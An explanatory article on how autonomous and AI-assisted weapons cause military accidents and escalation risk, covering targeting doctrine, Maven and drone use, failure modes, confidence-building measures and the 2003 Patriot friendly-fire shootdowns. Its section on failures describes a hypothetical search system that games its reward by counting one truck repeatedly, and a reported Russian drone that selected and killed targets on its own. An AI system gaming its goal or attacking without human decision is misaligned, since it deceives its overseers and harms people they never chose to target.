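# Military accidents and threats to peace from autonomous and AI-assisted weapons, and how states might reduce them

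## What military accidents, autonomous weapons and escalation are

A military accident is harm, or a use of force, that the leaders of the responsible state did not intend. People and machines can each cause one, and often do so together. Examples include a missile launching during maintenance and an air-defence crew firing at an airliner it mistook for a bomber. Friendly fire is a mistaken attack on one's own side or an ally. Such accidents are much older than computers. They concern diplomats as well as safety engineers because a foreign government sees the damage long before it learns whether it was intended, and may respond with force. Since about 2017, armed forces have been adding artificial intelligence (AI) to software that finds targets and to weapons that attack them, which changes how some accidents begin and how long people have to stop them.

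Whether an event counts as a military accident depends on intention. A raid that leaders order on a rival's airfield is a deliberate attack, even if they later regret it. Harm that a commander foresaw and accepted is not an accident either, even if nobody wanted it. For example, the law of armed conflict lets a commander attack a military target while expecting civilian deaths, provided that the expected deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers call this incidental harm. If the attack also kills people whom nobody knew were in the target building, those deaths are accidental.

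Recklessness is harder to separate from accident. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. A crew that recklessly skips a required check can cause an accident, and calling it an accident does not excuse them. But if leaders keep a practice that they know will probably kill the wrong people, they have accepted the harm in advance, and their claim that the deaths were accidental is weaker.

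The US military uses the term "unintended engagements" for cases where weapons hit something nobody meant them to hit. The term appears in its first directive on autonomy in weapons, from 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced the directive's list of causes of failure, most of which would also apply to weapons without AI. The list includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the list again in the revised 2023 directive.

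### One engagement, step by step

When an air-defence battery guards a port, its radar detects moving objects. The crew and their computer work out what an object is from its speed, height, course and any identifying signal it sends. Someone with the authority to do so then decides whether to attack. If they decide to attack, the battery fires, and the crew assesses what it hit. An error at one step carries into the next, so if the computer has labelled an airliner as a bomber, a prompt decision and an accurate shot only make things worse.

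Many attacks begin well before anyone detects anything. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, summarize the published doctrines of several armed forces in four phases. Commanders set goals, staff identify and list targets, units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Units use force only in the mission phase, but the decision to use it can originate in a target list drawn up months earlier.

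An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes targets or options for people who then decide. It can be used at almost every stage of targeting. While staff draw up target lists, it may suggest a person because their habits resemble those of existing suspects, recommend a munition, or estimate the danger to civilians. During a mission it can track a target. One Israeli system reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Afterwards it can help assess the damage. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting a campaign's overall goals more an aspiration than a fact.

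An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It operates only in the mission phase, when a single machine process handles identification, decision and firing. People decide beforehand, in general terms, what kind of object counts as a target, in what area and for how long. The official US definition is nearly the same and, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Scholars describe such an operator as "on the loop". A person "in the loop" has to choose or approve the target before the weapon attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says this arrangement roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

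A weapon can be autonomous without using AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and they have mostly declined to make AI part of the definition.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, nobody dies until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a real safeguard, but only as good as the time, training and independent information they have. The same hardware can be either kind of system. One switch changes the US Patriot air-defence system from a manual mode, in which an operator must fire, to an "auto-fire" mode, in which it attacks the selected target by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross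 (ICRC) holds that, whichever kind of system is used, the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and must answer for that judgement.

### How widely armed forces use AI at the end of 2026

AI-assisted targeting is now routine in the US military. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran during which a strike hit a school in the town of Minab, drove the growth. The Marine Corps received a wider licence on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*.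 Israel has also used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, for targeting, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI targeting had reduced harm in the first US experiments with it in Somalia. Supporters expect such tools to spare civilians by making targeting more accurate.

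It is easy to overcount autonomous weapons by including all drones, because most drones began as remote-controlled aircraft. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes, a figure that covers drones with and without AI. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only about 10,000, or 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

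The share has since risen fast. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for those that strike supply lines farther back. With terminal guidance, software steers the last stretch of the flight, so the drone can hit its target even when jamming has cut the operator's radio link. The operator has usually already picked the target. In March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still described AI in Ukrainian defence as mainly human-in-the-loop.

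There are exceptions on both sides of the front. The Bumblebee drone, which Ukrainian brigades fly, can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on drone autonomy. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that a Russian drone selected its own target in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in its wreckage.

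### How AI-enabled weapons fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, separates two forms of it: operators overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert, or they follow a wrong recommendation. The bias gets worse when a system has worked well for a long time, because people stop watching it. In 2003, US Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and they shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had trusted the system, and investigators did not find them negligent.

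Puscas also cites a hypothesis by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and the effect levels off among those who know a lot. If the hypothesis is right, a short training course could leave a crew worse at checking the AI than no course would.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which soldiers use it. It makes errors more likely, even in a good model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

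Armed forces look for such weaknesses through test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that establish what a system does and how it fails, before and during use. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a model which engineers have validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, even if its training data included the tropics, because the engineers keep adjusting it to the place where they test it. In war, the enemy also tries to create conditions that nobody tested, by tampering with data or disguising targets.

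The US Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons that cannot stay within their set limits to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This works for limits that a weapon can measure, such as time and place. It helps much less when the software misidentifies a truck in the desert, because it may not detect the error.

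Engineers can also give a model the wrong goal. Puscas imagines a search system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects. It learns to circle one truck and count it repeatedly. Developers catch many such faults in training, though Puscas doubts they will always be able to as systems grow more complex.

Opposing automated systems can cause an accident even when each works as designed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an AI system on a border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends it. A similar system on the other side could then treat the return fire as evidence of an attack. Neither army can rehearse this exchange properly because neither has the other's software. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, notes that states guard their military AI closely, and that secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst.

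The last general failure is losing the time to check. By the Pentagon's count, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Epic Fury, or about 340 a day. This average shows how much checking the whole force had to fit in. It does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams worked in parallel. Faster analysis could give staff more time for checks, but only if commanders use the hours saved for checking rather than for more targets. Garcia worries that in a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what has happened.

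### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is a step that makes a conflict wider or more violent. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended that step. Puscas describes a scenario in which a surveillance drone is flying along a contested border at a time of high tension. Its vision software fails over a confusing landscape of lakes and villages, and it strays into the neighbour's airspace. The neighbour may take this for a provocation or an attack.

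Inadvertent escalation starts when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect the other. For example, a navy might jam a neighbour's coastal radar to hide a convoy. With its radar jammed, the neighbour might conclude that an air raid is coming and send up its own bombers, starting an air war that the navy did not intend.

A single crisis can involve both an accident and escalation. If the neighbour in the first example bombs the base from which the stray drone took off, it believes it is responding to an attack. The drone's owner knows it attacked nobody, so it sees the raid as unprovoked. Better testing might have kept the drone on its own side of the border, but it would not have addressed the neighbour's guess about the owner's intentions, which led to the raid.

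### Confidence-building measures

States try to improve such guesses through confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting arms. Rivals can agree on these more easily than on disarmament because neither side has to give up any weapons.

The most general kind of confidence-building measure is information sharing, in which states tell each other about their forces, their doctrine or how they test weapons. Notification is narrower. A government announces a particular event in advance, such as a missile test or a large exercise, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. Communication measures keep a channel open for use when something has already gone wrong. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Rules of conduct set out how ships, aircraft or troops should behave when they meet, such as what distance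 to keep and which manoeuvres to avoid.

A notice can go to the wrong office, and a hotline call helps only if the caller knows what happened and the listener believes them. AI makes it harder for the caller to know, since a government may not be able to tell in the first hour why its own weapon fired. Garcia judges that confidence-building measures for military AI remain underdeveloped.

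## The claim that any military accident threatens peace everywhere

After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident spread fallout across Europe, the saying that a nuclear accident anywhere is a nuclear accident everywhere became popular. Alarm is usually the only effect of a stray missile that spreads to other countries, so the claim that any military accident threatens peace everywhere requires a separate argument. That argument has no standard version, but parts of it appear in several works.

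*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to claiming that any military accident threatens peace everywhere. Friendly fire, civilian deaths and poor judgement are routine in military operations. The paper warns that such mistakes could grow into a catastrophe if machines ran the fighting faster than people could step in. It bases its proposals on an interest in avoiding unintended war, which it attributes to all countries.

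### What the claim assumes

An accident endangers peace only if some government answers it with force. A government might do so because it mistakes the accident for an attack. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives another reason. If an accident kills a rival country's troops, that country's public may become so angry that its leaders find it hard to back down, even if they know the deaths were accidental.

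A military accident endangers third countries only if something spreads the conflict to them, as alliances can. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points to India and Pakistan, which for the first time have opposing great powers behind them, and to Sudan, where six outside states are involved and Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other. Nuclear weapons can also spread the danger. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram) models a conventional war that may turn into a nuclear exchange by accident, with a risk that depends on how long the fighting lasts.

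A military accident threatens peace everywhere mostly when it could involve nuclear weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons could do that in the near term, because of production limits and cost, and they see much more potential for catastrophe where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. An accident between two states with no nuclear weapons and no powerful allies may be a disaster for both but leave the rest of the world at peace.

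Finally, the claim assumes that rivals have a stake in each other's safety. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China may share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The two governments resumed talks about AI in May 2026, according to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026). But the interest is only partly shared. Cooperation may reduce miscalculation, but it may also leave each side with faster and more effective military AI, according to a paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). For example, a missile that never flies off course won't stray into a neighbouring country in peacetime, but it will also hit its targets there more reliably in a war.

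The claim is false if it means that every military accident threatens peace. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a later article by Scharre, reports that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, most of them inside the United States. A training crash in Texas gives foreign governments no reason to respond. Even accidents with nuclear weapons have not led to war. *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (Kahn 2022) recounts that the Pentagon published a list of 32 such accidents in 1981, and that details of hundreds more have come out since the Cold War.

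On the weak reading, accidents add some risk of war, usually a very small one, and the total is worth reducing because a war would do so much harm. Kahn takes this view of nuclear weapons. It is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost of reducing it and the secrecy states would have to give up.

### The path to war as a product

An accident must pass through several stages to become a war, and most stop at an early stage. The expected number of wars per year is the number of accidents per year multiplied by the share that gets through each stage. Every figure in this table is invented.

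| Stage | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that harm another state | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of those that the other state reads as deliberate | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of those that it answers with force | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Share of those that the two sides fail to contain | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Expected wars per year** | **0.005** | **0.6** |

In a calm year, 20 of the 1,000 accidents harm another state, which misreads 2 of them and responds with force to an average of 0.1. This leads to 0.005 wars a year, or one in 200 years. In a crisis, the same 20 accidents lead to 10 misreadings, 3 armed responses and 0.6 wars a year. Few crises last a year, but one month of crisis leads to 0.05 wars, the same risk as ten years of calm. The weapons are equally reliable in both columns, so the whole 120-fold difference comes from how governments interpret accidents and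 respond to them.

This also makes annual averages misleading. In a year with eleven calm months and one month of crisis, the expected number of wars is about 0.055. An analyst who averaged each share over the year and then multiplied the averages would get about 0.012, roughly a fifth of the right answer, because the bad values all occur in the same month. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* makes the point by comparing accidents to sparks in a forest. Most sparks go out, and whether one starts a fire often depends on how dry the forest is.

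Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* notes that analysts have no widely accepted way to estimate how likely such events are, which makes it hard to replace the invented figures with real ones. Kempkey and colleagues face the same problem in a similar calculation, which multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share that nobody de-escalates. They advise applying it to particular pairs of countries, because a worldwide average would mean little.

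The table also leaves out the public anger that Scharre describes. In calm periods, the other state correctly recognizes 18 of the 20 accidents as accidents. If it still responded with force to 1% of those, that would add 0.18 armed responses a year, more than the 0.1 that come from misreading accidents. Explaining an accident quickly is therefore only part of the remedy, because some victims will believe the explanation and still want revenge.

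### Where AI enters the product

AI could increase or reduce the number of accidents. Scharre observes that autopilots have made commercial flying safer and that automation could, in principle, give commanders tighter control over their forces. But armed forces lack the kind of data that civilian developers can collect. By 2019 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day, whereas war is rare and differs each time. The number of accidents also depends on how soldiers use AI. Resnick Samotin (2026), who studied automation bias with a survey experiment on 236 West Point cadets, describes the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

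Whether a rival misreads an accident depends on what it knows about the other side's forces and intentions. CNAS thinks AI could make misreadings more likely, because foreign governments cannot judge software as easily as they can count tanks. AI could also make them less likely by helping intelligence agencies see more of what their rivals are doing.

Autonomous weapons differ most from people in the decision to answer with force. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US leaders decided in advance to attack if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Soviet officers on the island shot one down without Moscow's approval. Although this military accident occurred at about the worst possible time, the Americans changed their minds about attacking. Scharre worries that an autonomous weapon would have carried out the original plan. A lieutenant can make sense of an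 order to defend a border without starting a war, but a weapon has only the rules someone wrote before the crisis and may follow them exactly.

States need time to contain a military accident, and machines can act too fast to allow it. Scharre compares this with the stock market, where trading programs operate in microseconds. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares lost nearly 10% of their value within minutes. Two years later, a faulty program at Knight Capital lost the firm $460 million in 45 minutes. Regulators responded to such crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can halt a battle between two states, so the states would have to agree on a way to halt it themselves.

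Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. If that is right, the nuclear powers with the most vulnerable arsenals deserve the most attention.

### The race argument

Competition could also cause more accidents before any fighting starts. Many people describe military AI as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* rejects the term but shares the concern about safety. It uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. In fiscal year 2020, the United States spent about $5 billion on AI-related defence research, around 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is too old to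 be a good guide to spending in 2026, but the argument about safety does not depend on it.

Safety depends on whether a government believes that its rival will field a system first. A government that believes this may cut testing short, and the rival, seeing this, may do the same. Both would then have weapons that fail more often, and neither would gain an advantage. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the argument and mentions that China and Russia have set targets for major military automation between 2028 and 2030.

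The best-documented example in Scharre's article is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Engineers had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. The condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

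This is good evidence that rushing a weapon's development can kill people, but weak evidence for a race between states. The V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign power was about to field a similar aircraft. The examples from the world wars are better evidence of a race. CNAS suggests that competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War, and notes that Germany invested in jets and ballistic missiles in the Second before either was mature. Both works acknowledge that the race is also restrained, because commanders want weapons that work and an army that fields unreliable ones harms itself first. Distribution shift weakens this restraint for AI, because good results in trials may not carry over to combat.

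### Can organizations prevent accidents?

If armed forces could bring the number of accidents close to zero, the other factors would hardly matter. Scholars of organizations have disagreed for decades about whether this is possible. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly or too rigidly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come with the design, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the others.

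Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were meanwhile studying organizations that seemed likely to fail often but rarely did, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. These researchers, who became known as high-reliability theorists, credited the low failure rate to constant training, leaders who put safety first, people and equipment that back each other up, and a willingness to let junior staff act on the spot. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a very junior sailor can stop a landing.

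The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, since no organization had better reasons to be careful. He found a long series of close calls in the archives, including several during the Cuban missile crisis. Officers also had reasons to hide or explain away failures, which kept their organizations from learning. La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never promised freedom from accidents and had only described how some organizations do unusually well. Both camps knew that no accidental nuclear war had occurred, but they disagreed about how much this was due to skill and how much to luck.

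The dispute still matters for automated weapons, and Bratton (2024), in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*, faults a recent book on the subject for not engaging with Sagan's side of it. Military AI seems to worsen both of Perrow's conditions. Fighting at machine speed tightens the coupling, and rival systems that nobody can test together add to the complexity. The success of aircraft carriers is less reassuring than it looks, because their crews practise the same dangerous task every day. This makes carriers a fair model for an AI system that helps manage routine air patrols, but a poor one for the first night of a war. If Perrow is even partly right, states should put some of their effort into managing what happens after an accident, and above all into keeping enough time for people to step in.

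### Has any war begun by accident?

*Is War Rational?* (Lindley, 2001) describes a basic split between scholars who explain wars by deliberate policy and those who explain them by miscalculation, misperception or accident. The historians who have looked hardest for a war that started without anyone deciding to fight conclude that there has never been one.

The British military historian Michael Howard wrote in the 1980s that he had yet to find an accidental war in history. Leaders were often surprised by the kind of war they got, but Howard thought this was different from starting one by mistake. He thought most wars came from too much reasoning, as governments worked out what some distant event might mean for their power and decided to fight before the danger grew. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and reached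 a similar conclusion.

The First World War is the usual example of an accidental war, in which alliances and mobilization plans supposedly dragged Europe into a conflict that nobody wanted. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, reports that modern research points to deliberate choices in 1914, and argues that much of international relations theory has not taken this research into account. The idea of accidental war still underpins theories of deterrence and bargaining, as well as the spiral model, in which each side's defensive steps alarm the other until they fight.

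The Japanese army's seizure of Mukden, in Manchuria, in September 1931 is a harder case, because the government in Tokyo had not authorized it. Blainey treats it as a rare exception to the rule that leaders choose their wars, but says it could hardly be called accidental, since the officers knew what they were doing. He is right about the officers, but to a foreign ministry trying to work out what Tokyo wanted, the seizure would have looked much like an accident, because the government had not ordered it and then had to decide whether to disown it.

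The historians' finding is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears. The product does not require a war that nobody decided to fight. One side can read an accident as an attack and order a response, and both sides can then choose to keep fighting. Howard would rightly call the result a deliberate war, but the accident still helped to cause it if the government would otherwise have stayed at peace. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by Erik Gartzke, offers a theoretical argument for allowing for such causes. It starts from the common view that states fight because they are unsure about each other. The same uncertainty is present in many disputes that end peacefully, so the theory cannot predict which ones will become wars, and chance must be part of the explanation.

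### Accidents as pretexts

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), who both worked on China policy in the White House, take Blainey's finding further in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*. They argue that an accident can give a government an excuse for war but cannot cause one. They cite two accidents between the United States and China. In 1999 an American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. Both accidents killed people and badly damaged relations, but war was never a serious possibility. Pottinger and Turpin say that if Beijing did go to war after such an accident, it would be because it had already decided that the time was right.

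Pottinger and Turpin think American fear of accidental war gives Beijing leverage, which should worry anyone who proposes hotlines. China has suspended military communications with the United States several times, and has typically restored them in return for concessions. Pottinger and Turpin think this fear may even encourage Chinese pilots to fly dangerously close to American planes, since a collision might persuade Washington to stay away.

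The argument is strongest when a government knows the event was an accident and wants a war anyway. Better safety can then do little more than remove an excuse, though an excuse is of some use to a leader who needs support at home or abroad. The argument is much weaker when the government does not know whether the event was an accident. Pottinger and Turpin's two cases both come from years when neither country expected to fight the other, so they belong in the calm column of the table. They assert that the same events would be just as unlikely to cause a war today, but neither case shows what would happen if a Chinese ship exploded during a blockade of Taiwan.

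### When the loss is a machine

Uncrewed weapons might make accidents less dangerous. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and this time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) begins *Wargame of Drones* with this contrast. He argues that a state loses less when its drone is shot down and its leaders are less angry, so they feel less need to weaken or punish the attacker.

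Lin-Greenberg tested this with wargames in which national security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down an American aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that some groups learned the aircraft was a drone and others learned it had a crew. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave in 2026, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and no team that lost a drone did. The players were American, however, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way.

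Restraint after a loss also has a drawback. If leaders think losing a drone matters little, they send drones into more disputes, and the other side shoots at them more readily. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports, for example, that in 2025 NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but intercepted three Russian fighters over Estonia without trying to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make confrontations more common as well as milder. If drones halved the share of accidents that a state answers with force but tripled the number that harm another state, the product of the two, and with it the risk of war, would rise by half.

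The wargames also cover only one side of the problem, because each team had lost a machine. An accident with an autonomous weapon could instead kill a foreign patrol. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a government would be calmer about its soldiers' deaths because the weapon had no pilot. Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

### What a record without war can prove

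The simplest and best objection to this claim is that armed forces have had enormous numbers of accidents since 1945, and hardly any can be blamed for a war. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) adds that leaders often hold back even after deliberate attacks. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers but did not start a war between the United States and Iran. The United States did go to war with Iran two years later, so that restraint had its limits.

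A record without accidental wars is more reassuring the longer it is. Suppose accidents start wars between two rivals at random, with a steady average rate of *r* a year. The probability of seeing no such war in 80 years, about as long as Washington and Moscow have been nuclear-age rivals, is e^(−80*r*). At the invented calm rate of 0.005 a year, this probability is 67%, so peace is the likely outcome. Even at one war every 27 years, it is about 5%. Eighty years without such a war are therefore good evidence against a very high rate, but they barely help distinguish a small risk from a negligible one. The table's crisis column is easier to test. At a rate of 0.05 a month, sixty months of crisis would pass without a war only about 5% of the time. If historians could find that many months that were as tense as the table assumes and passed without such a war, its crisis figures would be too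 pessimistic.

Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* offers an optimistic explanation for this good record. States work hard to avoid war because it is ruinous, and analysts who study only wars miss the quarrels that ended peacefully. None of the Cold War's proxy wars grew into a war between the great powers, but Kempkey and colleagues think that preventing this took constant effort, which sometimes barely succeeded. In their account, it depended on direct communication between the superpowers, hours in which to decide, patrons' ability to disown what their proxies did, and nuclear red lines that both sides understood.

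Both explanations fit the past record, but they have different implications for new weapons. If states contain accidents because war is ruinous, they should continue to do so whatever weapons they use. But if they contained past accidents because they had hours to think, the record will be a poor guide to what happens when weapons leave them only minutes. The second explanation is hard to test because anyone can credit a long peace to good management after the fact. It can be tested only by examining individual accidents to find out what kept them from escalating and whether faster or more automated weapons would have prevented that.

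## Friendly aircraft shot down in Iraq in 2003 and Kuwait in 2026

Three accidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 are among the best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon. In less than two weeks, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar. Patriot's computer followed rules that engineers had written by hand, not rules it had learned from data.

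Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. They fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They definitely stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth.

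The computer sorts the objects on its radar into categories, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, largely by how they fly. The crew sees the result as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but its transponder may also have failed, or the battery may lack the right codes.

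### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

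The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the eight contributing factors that the British inquiry found. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had based it on the many types in use around the world, so it was broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The inquiry thought they should have narrowed it to the missiles Iraq was known to have. Although nobody had trained a model, the fault resembles distribution shift, because a rule meant for any war worked badly in the conditions of the Iraq war.

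IFF failed both on the Tornado and at the battery. Ground crew had tested the jet's Mode 4 before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircrew did not know their IFF had failed, so they could not follow the procedures for flying without it. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it had no second way to check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that, with a fuller picture of the airspace, the battery's crew would probably have recognized the Tornado as a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

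Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry says about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the computer's classification to the Tornado's destruction. They may be timing different parts of the engagement. Even the longer times would not have helped the crew much without another source of information. Delaying fire would have helped, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

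### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the signal came from an enemy missile battery and fired at the radar in self-defence, CBS News reports. The weapon was an anti-radiation missile, the same type the Patriot crew in Kuwait had thought they were facing a day earlier. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

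Patriot had already made coalition pilots nervous. The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, describes pilots manoeuvring hard after a Patriot radar locked on to them, while calling frantically for someone to make the battery stop. The F-16's pilot and the battery's crew were both American, but in those few seconds the pilot did not know whose radar it was.

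### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired at once. The Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

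Hawley thinks the supposed ballistic missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. It found no missile and homed in on White's jet, which was in the area.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and headquarters agreed. A second battery, closer to the front, then made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more confident. In this version, headquarters ordered the launch. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the two accounts may never be reconciled.

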